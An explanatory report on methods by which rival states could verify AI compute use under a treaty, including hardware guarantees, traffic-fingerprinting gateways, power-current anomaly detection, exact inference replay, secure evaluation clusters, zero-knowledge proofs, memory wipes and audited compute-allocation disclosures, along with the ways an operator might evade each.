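Attestation reports what a chip has loaded, but hardware could also enforce rules. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes one such rule, a limit on how many AI chips can connect to one another. If chips at the reference site could connect only within their own scalable unit, they could still serve users but could not do a conventional training run across all sixteen units. A training method in which the units rarely communicate might get around this limit by using the ordinary network.

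*FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes a more adaptable mechanism, a "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", which would be added to AI chips to check compliance with whatever rules the parties have agreed on and could enforce them automatically. To earn the trust of rival states, the design would be fully open source and would have to withstand tampering even by a government. It would need a tamper-evident enclosure, a processor that both sides accept, an accurate record of the chip's calculations and software that compares the record with the rules. Engineers could add the mechanism by adapting a GPU's existing security processor, replacing its network card or modifying its memory.

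Baker and colleagues think that features inside the chip could ultimately leave the smallest margin of error, because no other method can record as much of what the chip does. But this approach has severe problems. Chips that lack secure features may need replacing, and new designs take years to reach the market. As with the registry, older chips would still be a large part of the stock a year after every factory had switched to the new designs.

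Automatic enforcement also raises a political problem, because a device that can block a forbidden job can probably shut down a permitted one too. China's cyber regulator accused Nvidia's H20 of making this possible. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. That might reassure a state that fears a rival's kill switch, if it believes the hardware really requires every approval.

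### Lucid Computing's testbed

The start-up Lucid Computing sells verification software based on TEEs. Outsiders can use it to get a yes-or-no answer about whether a particular model is running or whether a chip is training, according to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification*. Customers can download the signed evidence and check it with the chip vendor themselves, so they do not have to trust Lucid, though they do have to trust the vendor.

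Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan to collect other kinds of evidence from two servers, each with eight H100s, at a government-funded research institute that runs real workloads. The system is supposed to verify where the chips are, how the operator uses them and which model they have loaded. An extra circuit board starts before the server, checks the server's built-in software and signs readings of its power use. A programmable network card restricts the traffic and records statistics about it, but not its contents. Another machine in the cluster compares this evidence with a signed list of declared jobs.

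The testing arrangement may prove more valuable than the equipment. The institute decides how to attack the system and does not show Lucid the test plan in advance. The two have agreed to publish the results even if the attacks succeed. If the 18-month project goes to plan, it will be one of the few in this field to reach an adversarially tested pilot, though on only sixteen GPUs. Lucid has set out the design and targets but has not yet reported results.

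Lucid aims to estimate the amount of computation from power readings with an error of at most 10%. On its testbed of sixteen GPUs, a 10% error equals the output of one or two GPUs. At the reference site, a consistent 10% error could hide the work of about 920 GPUs, which is more than a scalable unit. Lucid calls scaling up to 100,000 chips unsolved and says the work is "not a treaty-grade verification stack".

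### Fingerprinting the traffic

A verifier that cannot trust the chips can record what passes through their cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, published in June 2026, specifies a Secure Gateway Device that does this where a datacenter connects to the outside world. The device sits behind the equipment that decrypts users' requests, so it normally handles readable text. If the operator also encrypts traffic inside the building, the device records the encrypted traffic and the prover has to keep the keys.

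The verifier does not receive the text. An answer on its way from a model to a user goes through these steps:

1. Cleaning: the device overwrites any part of the message's packaging that could carry a hidden signal. It also holds the data briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule, so that the timing carries no message either.
2. Splitting: glass splitters send copies of the light to equipment from each side. A splitter contains no electronics, so there is no software in it to sabotage.
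3. Hashing: a processor that the verifier relies on computes a hash for each group of data packets.
4. Committing: the hashes, and nothing else, travel to the verifier on a separate fiber. Both sides note the time at which they arrive. From then on, the prover cannot change its records without creating a mismatch.
5. Cross-checking: another splitter gives the prover a copy of what the verifier receives. The prover computes the same hashes from its own records and confirms that no other information has left.

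The prover keeps the full text. Later, the verifier picks a hash at random, and the prover has to produce the data behind it for recomputation.

The cleaning step matters because ordinary internet traffic contains many arbitrary choices that can carry hidden data. When a computer opens a connection, it picks a port number, and choosing 5000 instead of 5001 can convey one bit. At 1,000 connections a second, that adds up to more than 10 megabytes a day. The device replaces such numbers with random ones and translates them back when the reply comes.

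If one state supplied the random numbers alone, it could hide a message in them, so the two states generate them together using a procedure known as a coin flip. Each side's equipment chooses a number and sends the other side a hash of it as a commitment. Once both hashes have arrived, the two sides reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit. Neither can steer the result, because each must commit to its number before seeing the other's. The equipment does this in bulk beforehand so that users do not have to wait.

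The hashing equipment could send secrets to the verifier by varying when it releases its hashes. A device controlled by the prover therefore evens out their timing, and the verifier uses another splitter to check that this device has not altered the hashes. Each side distrusts the other's electronics but can watch everything they send, so the design does not need a chip that both states trust.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* also proposes computing each hash on several simple devices from separate supply chains and comparing the results. To falsify the record, a prover would have to compromise all the devices at once and make them produce plausible hashes, since a missing hash would reveal the attack. If two devices produced different hashes, the states would still argue over which one was at fault.

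### Choosing what goes into a hash

The number of packets each hash covers is a compromise. Hashing every packet separately would require the verifier to store an enormous number of hashes, while hashing once a month would mean repeating a month's work for a single check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives an example in which every packet holds one token and every hash covers 150 packets. If two users receive answers of 120 and 70 tokens, the first hash covers all of the longer answer and the first 30 tokens of the other, and the next hash covers the remaining 40. The prover has to remember this arrangement to reproduce the hashes.

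Very small groups would also expose users' conversations. A verifier can't reverse a hash, but it can guess a text, hash it and check whether the result matches. A specialised chip like those used to mine Bitcoin can try about 5 × 10²⁰ guesses in a month. That is enough to recover almost any meaningful sequence of up to about seven tokens, unless the packet also contains something unpredictable, such as an exact time. Putting ten tokens in each packet, or a hundred packets under each hash, makes guessing infeasible.

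Storage is affordable even under pessimistic assumptions. Chat services often send each token in its own wrapper of about 200 bytes. If each of the 9,216 GPUs at the reference site produced 10,000 tokens a second, the prover would have to store about 580 million gigabytes a year. At €500 for a 28-terabyte drive, storing a year of records would cost about €10 million, or roughly 2% of what the racks cost. Storing only the tokens and rebuilding the wrappers when needed would cut this cost to a small fraction.

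### From a simulation to a working site

Nobody has yet built the Secure Gateway Device. The researchers simulated it in Python, a relatively slow programming language, and the simulation processed about 39 megabits a second. The table compares this rate with the traffic a real tap would have to handle. The figure for user traffic uses the same assumptions as the storage estimate, and the 400-gigabit links are the ones Nvidia fits to its GB200 racks.

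| Traffic | Data rate | Multiple of the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Python simulation | 39 Mbit/s | 1 |
| One typical link at a datacenter's edge | 100 Gbit/s | 2,600 |
| All answers from the reference site | 147 Gbit/s | 3,800 |
| One GPU's link to the compute fabric | 400 Gbit/s | 10,000 |
| All such links in one scalable unit | 230 Tbit/s | 5.9 million |

For user traffic, the gap is less serious than it looks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a reconfigurable chip costing about $4,000 could hash 410 gigabits a second with an eighth of its circuits. Engineers have built traffic cleaners that run at 100 gigabits a second. The German stock exchange uses dozens of fast taps to record trades, in a business where some traders have strong reasons to hide what they do.

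In all these precedents, the owner trusts the equipment. The cross-checks between two hostile owners are the new part of the design, and they exist only as a schematic. The researchers expect a demonstration to take a small team a few months. It would need one server, one gateway and a second server for checking, so the lack of a prototype is due more to a lack of money and people than to physical obstacles.

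Even a perfect gateway would leave the largest leak open. Chips round off numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, so a verifier who repeats a calculation has to tolerate small discrepancies. A prover can hide a message in that tolerance, at an estimated 0.1 bits per token. If every GPU is answering users at full speed and the prover manipulates every answer, the leak across the whole reference site is about 9 Mbit/s, or 1,800 times the 5 kbit/s allowance for an enclosure. At that rate, the prover could send out a one-terabyte model in about ten days. Making recomputation exact would largely close the leak.

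Faked breakdowns are a minor worry by comparison. They could be used to send information by cutting answers short at chosen tokens, but at normal failure rates a fleet of 200,000 GPUs could send only about a kilobit a day this way.

A gateway at the edge of the site also records nothing about work that stays inside. To see the gradients of a training run, the verifier would have to tap the compute fabric, where the last two rows of the table apply. Baker and colleagues expect the strongest network taps to need redesigned hardware next to the chips. They also list as unsolved the problem of showing from the recorded traffic that a cluster ran the declared job and nothing else. Until then, a verifier with only an edge tap has to infer hidden work from time that the declared work doesn't account for.

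### Measuring the supply current

A GPU draws current in different patterns when it trains, answers requests or waits. A sensor on its supply cable can pick up these patterns without relying on the machine's software. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested how well these patterns reveal hidden training. The experiment used one GPU, an Nvidia H200 NVL, and one model with 168 million weights, about 4,000 times smaller than DeepSeek-R1. The sensor was a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable, and it took almost 200,000 readings a second over 23.4 hours.

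Previous studies trained software on labelled examples to recognise AI training. Kimpson cites two that reached 97% and 98% accuracy, but their detection rates fell, in one case to 43%, when the operator used some kinds of disguise that were not in those examples. Following a proposal by Scher and Thiergart, Kimpson instead has the verifier record only the work that the operator has declared and raise an alarm at anything that looks different. To escape detection, a hidden job then has to resemble the declared work closely, rather than merely look unlike training.

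The method divides the recording into five-second windows and describes the shape of the current in each with 25 numbers. A program learns what declared work looks like and scores each new window by how unusual it is. The method sets the threshold using a separate recording of declared work, so that 5% of that recording's windows exceed it. Because a single window can be misleading, the monitor raises an alarm only when three out of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

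This detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained forbidden training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five different ways. On a separate test day, Kimpson inserted bursts of training, lasting from about five seconds to four minutes, into declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 bursts that the recording captured in full, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. Kimpson counted 47 of these as detected even though an alarm was already on when the training began.

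The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It raised none during inference, which ran for less than half an hour. That is too short a test to rule out a true rate of up to 6.3 false alarms per hour of inference, which would overwhelm inspectors across a fleet.

The experiment had other limits that make its results hard to extrapolate. The test day included only one of the five disguises, and the results for the other four come from recordings that Kimpson also used during development. The best-hidden run scored only just above the threshold. None of the disguises adapted to the detector, and Kimpson left out the disguise that had caused the most trouble in the earlier studies. Kimpson also did not test one sensor on several GPUs at once, although large training runs use thousands of GPUs and a datacenter rack feeds many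 from a shared supply.

An alarm means that the GPU did something undeclared, which need not be training. Undeclared non-AI test programs, such as plain matrix multiplication, kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares this to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not establish guilt. The approach therefore suits an agreement under which operators must declare everything they run. A cloud provider with thousands of customers would have a much longer list to declare, and Kimpson did not test how well the method works with a list that long.

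### A spoiled baseline

The most serious weakness is the baseline, a recording of declared work. The verifier has to make this recording on the operator's chips while the operator controls what they run. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor will classify training as normal.

The recording that set the threshold contained 340 windows, about 28 minutes. When Kimpson added only 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to it, the monitor stopped detecting the best-hidden run altogether. The monitor raised no extra alarms on declared work, so it would have seemed to the verifier to be working normally.

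An honest mistake can do the same damage. In one trial, Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings used to teach the monitor what was normal but included it in those used to set the alarm threshold. Idle time then looked so unusual that the threshold rose above the scores of real training. The monitor missed all 188 bursts and raised no false alarms. When Kimpson left idle time out of both sets, the error was obvious because the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the GPU's idle time.

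A verifier can test a monitor by running a job known to be training. This would have exposed the honest mistake, since that monitor flagged only 0.17% of undisguised training. It could have missed the 90 seconds of sabotage, because the sabotaged monitor still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training and missed only training that resembled declared work. The test job therefore has to be about as hard to detect as the violation the verifier fears.

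Kimpson's main remedy is for the verifier to witness the recording, but watching a GPU does not reveal what it is computing. The verifier would also need proof that the chip ran only the declared work, such as software that both sides had inspected, or recomputation of everything the chip did during the recording. This is the original problem again, but it is manageable because it covers a few supervised sessions instead of years of operation. One session is not enough, since in a rough check, baselines from a single day flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days.

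### What each method sees, and whom it requires one to trust

| Method | What it can reveal | Whom the verifier has to trust | Can it be a retrofit? | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Which software and model a chip loaded | The chip's maker, and the owner not to break into it | Only on chips that already support it | In commercial use; physical attacks have broken it |
| Governance hardware | Potentially every calculation and connection | Whoever designs and makes the hardware | Mostly not; some versions could replace a network card | Designs |
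| Network tap | Everything that crosses the tapped cable | Its own equipment, and the guards and inspectors who rule out other paths | Yes at the site's edge; much harder between chips | A simulation at 39 Mbit/s |
| Power sensor | Whether the work resembles what the operator declared | Its own sensor, and whoever vouches for the baseline | Yes, though nobody has shown it on a large cluster | One GPU and one small model |

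For two hostile states, the column on trust probably matters most. Chips that report on themselves offer the most detail, but the verifier has to trust the other side's manufacturers. The verifier can make taps and sensors in its own factories, but then the prover needs reassurance about what they reveal. Splitters provide that for the tap, because they let the prover see every bit that leaves. A power sensor would need a similar arrangement, because at 200,000 readings a second its raw signal might reveal details of the model. The prover would want the signal analyzed on site and only an alarm sent out.

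Taps and sensors can also each detect activity that the other would miss. To check that only approved models run, the verifier needs the tap's record of requests and answers, because Kimpson's method has not been shown to distinguish similar models reliably. A secret research job that sends out a few kilobytes would barely appear in that record, but it would keep the GPUs busy when they should be idle, or change the pattern of their current while they serve users. A power sensor might detect this if the baseline is sound.

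## Checking the record without exposing secrets

When a gateway hashes a site's traffic, the verifier gets only the hashes and the prover keeps the original text. To check that an approved model wrote the answers, someone has to rerun a sample of the work. This is difficult because the prover will not give its weights to a rival, and the verifier will not trust a rerun done on the prover's own machines.

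Version 0.2 of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a secure evaluation environment for this job. It consists of at least three small clusters of computers inside the prover's datacenter, cut off from every other network. The prover relies on one cluster, the verifier on another and a third party on the last. The clusters use different hardware and software, so a single flaw is unlikely to affect all of them.

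### One challenge from start to finish

Suppose the verifier wants to check an answer that the reference site sent to a user last week. The challenge would go through these steps:

1. Choosing: the verifier picks a random stretch of the record and sends its hashes into the environment over a one-way optical link. One end has only a laser and the other only a detector. The prover watches the link to confirm that nothing comes back.
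2. Supplying: the prover gives every cluster the data behind those hashes, its own description of the job, and the technical details needed to repeat it.
3. Matching: each cluster hashes the data, compares the result with the verifier's list, and reassembles the packets into a request and an answer.
4. Rerunning: each cluster repeats the calculation and compares the result with the record.
5. Screening: each cluster applies the agreement's rules. In the reference case, this could mean comparing a hash of the weights with those of the approved models.
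6. Releasing: the clusters compare their verdicts. If they agree, both states receive the same short message. After a pass, it contains only the hashes that the verifier asked about. After a failure, it can also point to the suspicious ones.

Choosing a useful stretch of the record is hard because the tap groups packets without regard to where a message begins or ends. Ten seconds of the record from a scalable unit at full speed could hold 58 million tokens from many users. The draft therefore lets the prover label the hashes, for example as the answer to a particular request. The verifier does not have to trust these labels, because the clusters check them against the data.

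Rerunning a large model takes fast AI chips, which are too complex for either state to trust fully. Each cluster therefore splits the work between a simple, carefully built controller and an untrusted AI server. The controller sends the server the inputs but withholds the prover's claimed result, so a sabotaged server cannot fake a match.

The environment is still a paper design. The draft does not specify how to install the machines securely, how to power them, or which device should feed in the data. It also leaves open whether the verifier's end of the link should be abroad or in a guarded room near the site, and it sets no limit on how much information may leak through technical failures.

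### Why a rerun gives different numbers

Running the same model twice on the same request often gives slightly different numbers. Chips round to a limited number of digits as they go, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. With four digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 1,001.

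The order of addition depends on the type of chip, the software version, and how several chips divide up the model. It also depends on the batch size, the number of requests the chips process together, which changes from moment to moment on a busy server. The resulting rounding differences are tiny. But a model scores every possible next token, and when two scores are nearly equal, a tiny difference can change which token comes next. After that, the rerun may have little in common with the original answer.

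A verifier can avoid this divergence by feeding the recorded answer back into the model and comparing the scores at each token. This is also faster, because the model can process the whole text in one pass. The verifier then has to decide how large a mismatch to accept.

*DiFR* (2025) treats this as a statistical test between two explanations. Either the operator followed the agreed specification and the mismatch is harmless noise, or the operator changed something, such as the weights, the numerical precision or the settings for picking tokens. The verifier condenses the mismatch into one score and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold.

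To set the threshold, the verifier can run honest work on every permitted combination of chips and software and see how large the mismatches get. If the mismatch for an honest answer exceeds the threshold once in 10,000 times, a verifier that checks 3,200 answers a day will get a false alarm about every three days. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but makes cheating harder to detect.

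Models usually pick tokens partly at random, so the specification in *DiFR* includes the seed, a number that determines the random choices. A prover that chose its own seeds could try many of them until an answer contained a hidden message. The two states would therefore need to generate the seeds jointly, as they do with the gateway's random numbers.

### What a tolerance leaves room to hide

When the verifier would accept either of two tokens, the prover can convey up to one bit by choosing between them. Such choices account for the 9 Mbit/s leak estimated for the reference site. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* estimates that current prototypes cannot account for about 1% of output, and argues that this share would have to fall below 0.01% to slow training substantially. At 1%, a prover could secretly use its declared servers to generate practice attempts for reinforcement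 learning, then smuggle out the best ones for training in a hidden datacenter. These thresholds come from about a week's research, and the author has since become more optimistic that verifiers could meet some of them at short notice.

A tolerance can also hide extra work. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested which changes a verifier can detect when it reruns work on a different type of chip. Most of the tests used Nvidia's A100 and H100. The table shows the mismatch after each change divided by the mismatch from switching chips alone. A ratio near 1 means the verifier could not detect the change.

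| What differed from the declaration | While reading a prompt | While writing an answer | Detectable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the compressed weights | 26.7 | 21.0 | Yes |
| Software for the model's attention step | 10.5 | 5.0 | Yes |
| Routine for handling the same compressed weights | 0.99 | 0.95 | No |
| Batch size | 1.08 | 1.03 | No |
| Number of chips sharing each calculation | 0.90 | Not tested | No |

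The result for batch size matters most for a treaty. A prover could declare that a server had processed eight requests together when the batch also included four secret ones. A verifier checking the eight on another type of chip, and allowing a tolerance for differences in the results, would find nothing wrong with them.

### Reproducing every bit

A check based on exact reruns would not need to allow for any differences. Cankaya argues that exact reruns are usually possible, because most of the apparent randomness comes from unrecorded conditions. When these conditions stayed fixed, repeated runs matched bit for bit. In one test, ten runs on each of seven types of Nvidia GPU showed no variation within any type. The only true randomness came from certain routines for compressed models, which add partial results in whatever order they arrive.

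The prover would have to record the type of chip, the exact weights, how the model was split across chips, the software versions and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes during normal operation, and recording it takes one whole number per step.

The verifier does not need the same chips. Cankaya wrote an emulator that runs on ordinary processors and imitates every rounding step of several Nvidia GPUs. In one test on part of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate numbers. The main failure occurred on the H100 with a text of only 100 tokens. Nvidia's software had switched to a proprietary routine, which caused 38% of the numbers in one step to differ. Most tests covered individual blocks of the model, and all were limited to Nvidia chips.

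An emulator suits rival states because each can run it on processors that it trusts. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, Cankaya estimates that about three server processors could check 3,200 average requests a day, before allowing for the extra work of emulation. That many checks would have a 96% chance of catching a prover that misreports 0.1% of its records. Emulation probably multiplies the computation by at least ten, and a tenfold increase would bring the total to about 30 processors. In a pessimistic case, with ten times as many requests and much longer texts, the same tenfold increase would bring the total to thousands of processors. Nobody has yet run the emulator on a model of that size.

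Even with an exact match, a verifier cannot always determine the batch size. When a model in Cankaya's tests read a prompt of more than about 4,000 tokens, adding other requests to the batch no longer changed the result. Cankaya cites usage data with an average prompt of about 5,400 tokens, so for many requests the verifier would have to look for hidden requests in the same batch using the numbers computed while the model writes its response.

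A prover could remove these traces by using software that gives the same result at any batch size. According to Cankaya, an early version from Thinking Machines Lab reduced speed by about 20%, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its V4 models. Such software makes reruns simpler but also hides undeclared requests. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could instead require software that rounds in a way that reveals what the verifier needs to know.

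Exact replay would also complicate software updates. In one of Cankaya's comparisons, a major update to Nvidia's software changed a model's internal numbers by 1–5%. The verifier would have to keep a working emulation of every version the prover had used, for as long as it might want to check the records.

### Replaying a training run

The reference agreement allows declared training runs, and a verifier may want to check that these runs match their declarations. Training is harder to replay than inference because the calculations that adjust the weights more often use routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya did not test training, but notes that predictable replacements exist and that developers of leading models already prefer them.

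*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a check for customers who pay someone else to train a model. The trainer saves the weights at points during training and commits to them with a tree of hashes. An auditor then repeats the training, with controls that make the rounding match across different GPUs. If the final weights differ, the auditor and trainer compare hashes at the halfway point and keep halving the disputed stretch until they find the first wrong step. This takes about 20 comparisons for a million steps.

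However, the auditor has to repeat the whole run, which would be very expensive for a leading model. A treaty verifier could instead rerun randomly chosen steps from the saved weights, but it might miss a brief deviation. A reply in the comments on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until training checks are ready.

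### Could the verifier's machines steal the model?

The evaluation environment puts programmable machines that the verifier controls next to the prover's weights and its users' conversations. If one of these machines had a hidden way to communicate, it could be used to steal that data. The draft therefore keeps all secret data, even encrypted, inside the prover's building. Before anything leaves the environment, the clusters compare their outputs. The prover's equipment then converts the outgoing light into an electrical signal and back to light, as at the boundary of a scalable unit.

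Both states also have to approve every program that the clusters run. Otherwise, a verifier could repeatedly ask whether a document contained particular words and piece together its contents from the answers. Approval would be harder for AI models that screen conversations for banned uses, because nobody can fully predict their outputs and a user's text may contain instructions designed to manipulate those outputs.

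A malicious cluster could still send information by failing checks on purpose. The draft counts one bit for each failure and calls for a limit on failures, but choosing when to fail can convey more. If the environment performs 3,200 checks a day and the rules allow one to fail, the cluster can convey almost 12 bits a day by choosing which one, enough to leak a 256-bit encryption key in about three weeks. Releasing one combined verdict a day would reduce the leak to one bit a day, so the same key would take more than eight months. However, the verifier would then know less about where to look after a failure.

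Arms control offers a partial precedent. CIVET, a system described in the draft, analyses radiation from a nuclear warhead and gives inspectors only a yes-or-no answer. But nuclear researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with very simple devices. The evaluation environment does not need a chip that both sides trust, but each state still has to secure machines powerful enough to run a large AI model.

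If every datacenter has its own environment, secrets never have to leave the site, but there are more places where they could leak. A few shared environments would be easier to guard, but the prover would have to send its weights and records to them.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, the statement would be that an approved model produced the recorded answer from the recorded request. If generating such proofs took little enough computation, no machine under the verifier's control would need access to the weights or the text.

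To make a proof, the prover rewrites the model's calculation as a large set of equations that link each intermediate result to the next, and commits to all the values. It must then answer mathematical tests that it could not have predicted when it committed. If any equation is false, the answers will almost certainly fail. The prover mixes random numbers into the answers so that they don't reveal the values.

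Proofs still take a lot of computing time. According to the draft, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights. The same chip can do the calculation itself in well under a second. At 803 seconds per proof, one A100 can produce about 108 proofs a day. A 95% chance of catching a prover that misreports 0.1% of its records requires about 3,000 proofs a day, which would occupy 28 A100s.

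For a model 100 times larger, the draft assumes that the computation per proof rises with the square root of the model's size. The same 3,000 proofs would then need about 280 A100s, equal in number to 3% of the chips at the reference site. The estimate extrapolates far beyond the 13-billion-weight model that zkLLM handled. If the computation rose in proportion to size, the proofs would need about 2,800 A100s.

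Even if proofs were faster, their results would differ slightly from a GPU's because proof systems calculate with whole numbers. To remove the tolerance for these differences, the proof would have to include every rounding decision, and nobody has shown how much computation that would take. zkLLM also requires the prover to publish the model's architecture, which many companies keep secret.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang note in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that rules based on training compute currently depend on developers' own reports. They argue that zero-knowledge proofs could verify the training of leading models instead.

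### Accounting for all of a chip's capacity

Neither a rerun nor a proof can show that the chips did nothing besides the declared work. To check for undeclared work, the verifier has to compare the site's full capacity with the chip time and memory that all the declared requests needed, which it can estimate from the sampled requests.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests that the declared work should account for more than 95% of the computation, because a state might be able to hide about 5% of its chips in secret datacenters anyway and would gain little from hiding a smaller share at declared sites. At the reference site, 5% equals the output of about 460 GPUs.

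Real sites have quiet periods, when a chip that is secretly busy may look idle to a network tap. One remedy is to fill spare memory with data the verifier specifies, leaving no room for a hidden model. *Notes on software based compute usage verification* describes such a "memory exhaustion protocol" as an exchange over a set period, after which the verifier decides whether to report a violation.

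The verifier also has to know that the data is in the memory it is testing. Response time can help, because a server can read its own memory in about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds. According to the draft, nobody seems to have shown that a probe on the network can reliably tell the two apart.

A prover could also exaggerate how much capacity its declared work needs. It might declare slow software, run a faster version and use the time saved for a secret job. An exact rerun would expose the faster version if the two versions rounded differently, but not if they gave identical numbers. The draft does not yet specify how to do the accounting, because that part is meant to rely on unpublished research.

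### Wiping the memory

An undeclared model has to stay in a machine's memory to be useful. If the operator regularly erases everything in memory and reloads only approved weights, the prover has to smuggle the undeclared model back in each time.

A machine can prove that it has erased its memory by filling that memory with random-looking data specified by the verifier, who then asks for the values at randomly chosen locations. A machine that had kept a large secret model would not have room for all the data, so it would soon give a wrong answer.

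samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, describes tests of this method by the engineering company Amodo Design. Sending the data to a full rack over a fast link would take two to three hours, so the machine generates it from a short starting number instead. This creates an opportunity to cheat, because the machine could delete some values and recalculate them on request. To prevent this, Amodo makes each value depend on a long chain of earlier ones. Its test processor could calculate about 41,000 hashes in the one millisecond allowed for a reply, so Amodo designed the chains to require at least 65,536.

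Extrapolating from these tests, Amodo estimates that wiping a GB200 compute tray, one of the servers in a rack, would take 43 minutes without its disks. With disks, wiping a GB200 system could take more than 24 hours. A weekly wipe would take about 0.4% of operating time without disks and 14% with them. Moving the disks outside the enclosure would avoid most of the delay, but operators would have to redesign their storage. Amodo has corrected these estimates once, after finding that its first version left out part of the security requirement.

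The memory of all the connected machines has to be full at the same time, or the prover could move a hidden model from one machine to another. Some memory has to remain untouched because it holds the basic software that performs the wipe. Amodo aims to keep this below one gibibyte, which is too small for a leading model but could hold about twenty 50-megabyte adapters. Network switches also have memory, and Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe it.

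Weekly wipes would stop a prover from building up a hidden model over several months, but they would be much less effective against the reinforcement-learning scheme, in which the prover keeps sending in small updated models. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* calls for wipes every few minutes to defeat that scheme, but wipes can't be that frequent if each takes 43 minutes.

### When a check fails

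An honest site will sometimes fail a check, but the draft treats a prover's failure to produce data that matches a committed hash as conclusive. This rule is strict because a year of records from the reference site could fill about 20,000 hard drives, and some will break. The prover would have to keep a second copy, for perhaps €10 million a year, so that it could not use a broken drive as an excuse.

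A rerun that gives the wrong answer is more ambiguous, since the cause could be fraud, a software bug, a flipped bit or an engineer having recorded the wrong software version. If the clusters disagree with one another, the fault may lie in the evaluation environment.

These causes leave different patterns. A flipped bit usually affects one calculation and does not recur, while a software bug tends to return whenever the same version meets the same conditions. A prover that regularly substitutes an unapproved model will produce mismatches in many of the requests that model answered. More checks can therefore help to separate them. The escalation procedure that the draft leaves open might look like this:

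1. The clusters repeat the calculation. If the mismatch disappears, the two sides log a fault in the evaluation environment.
2. The prover has one day to correct its technical declaration. Corrections count towards an agreed limit, so that it cannot keep guessing until something fits.
3. The verifier checks several hundred more records from the same machines and the same hours. If they all pass, the two sides log an isolated fault.
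4. If more records fail, the prover has to reproduce the mismatch on a spare server while inspectors watch. A genuine software bug should reappear.
5. If the prover cannot do so by a fixed deadline, the inspectors record a violation.

Without the deadline and the limits, a prover could keep an investigation open indefinitely. The burden of proof also has to shift to the prover at some point, since only the prover has full access to the machines. An honest state might then face a false finding of violation over a fault it could not explain. It would probably accept that risk only if trials had shown such faults to be very rare.

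Isolated faults need a separate limit. At the request rate the draft assumes for a large fleet, the reference site would handle about 780 million requests a day. If the agreement excused one unexplained mismatch in 10,000 requests, a prover could pass off up to 78,000 forbidden requests a day as faults. With 3,200 checks a day, the verifier would need about a month to distinguish that fault rate from one twice as high with reasonable confidence. A sensible limit depends on how often honest sites produce such mismatches, which the draft leaves to future tests.

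## Auditing what companies report

Network taps, power sensors and exact reruns all depend on equipment that nobody has finished building. AI companies could start sooner by logging what their chips do and letting outsiders audit the logs. The logs would remain useful after the equipment arrived, because inspectors using sensors to find undeclared work would need a record of declared work to compare the readings with.

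*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) gives a detailed plan for such audits. Dean and Larsen work with the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. They want companies to slow down by moving chips from research that makes AI more capable to serving customers or safety research. Each company would regularly publish how it divides its computing, and an independent auditor would check the figures.

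In the post that introduced the plan, Larsen and Dean (2026) consider a 15% cap starting in January 2027. They roughly estimate that it would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better successors, by a year. They published quickly and say they are "not very confident in any given detail".

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every plan to slow AI development needs such disclosures, unless it switches off the chips. Without them, a company could do whatever the plan forbids on chips that nobody monitors. Lifland wants the disclosures to cover research as well as large training runs. If companies delayed training but kept improving their algorithms, the unused improvements would pile up, and capabilities could jump once training resumed.

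The reference agreement has no cap on research. Its two states would use company logs mainly as declarations, so they would care less about the published percentages than about whether the logs include every training run.

### From a single job to a public total

Suppose a company reports using 1,000,000 GPU-hours over two weeks, including 200,000 (20%) for capabilities research. If a GPU-hour means one H100 working for one hour, the total corresponds to about 3,000 H100s running around the clock.

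To produce this report, the company first makes a database entry for every job. Each entry records who or what started the job, the type of chip, the time and the GPU-hours used. For research jobs, the company adds the code and data. For jobs that answer requests or monitor for misuse, it adds the model and the number of tokens. It also keeps transcripts, unless it has promised a customer not to retain their text. AI agents can launch research jobs, so the entries link each job to the agent that started it and to any jobs it started in turn.

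The company then converts hours on different chips into a common unit. In the example, it might have used 600,000 hours on H100s and 160,000 hours on B200s. If one B200 counts as 2.5 H100s, the B200s contribute 400,000 hours, for a total of 1,000,000. Capabilities research that took 80,000 hours on B200s then counts as 200,000 hours, or 20% of the total. Without the conversion, the company could report the same research as 80,000 hours out of 760,000, or 10.5%.

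The conversion rate is debatable because a newer chip's advantage depends on the job. If one B200 counted as only two H100s, the share in the example would fall to 17.4%. Dean and Larsen therefore ask companies to publish the rates they use.

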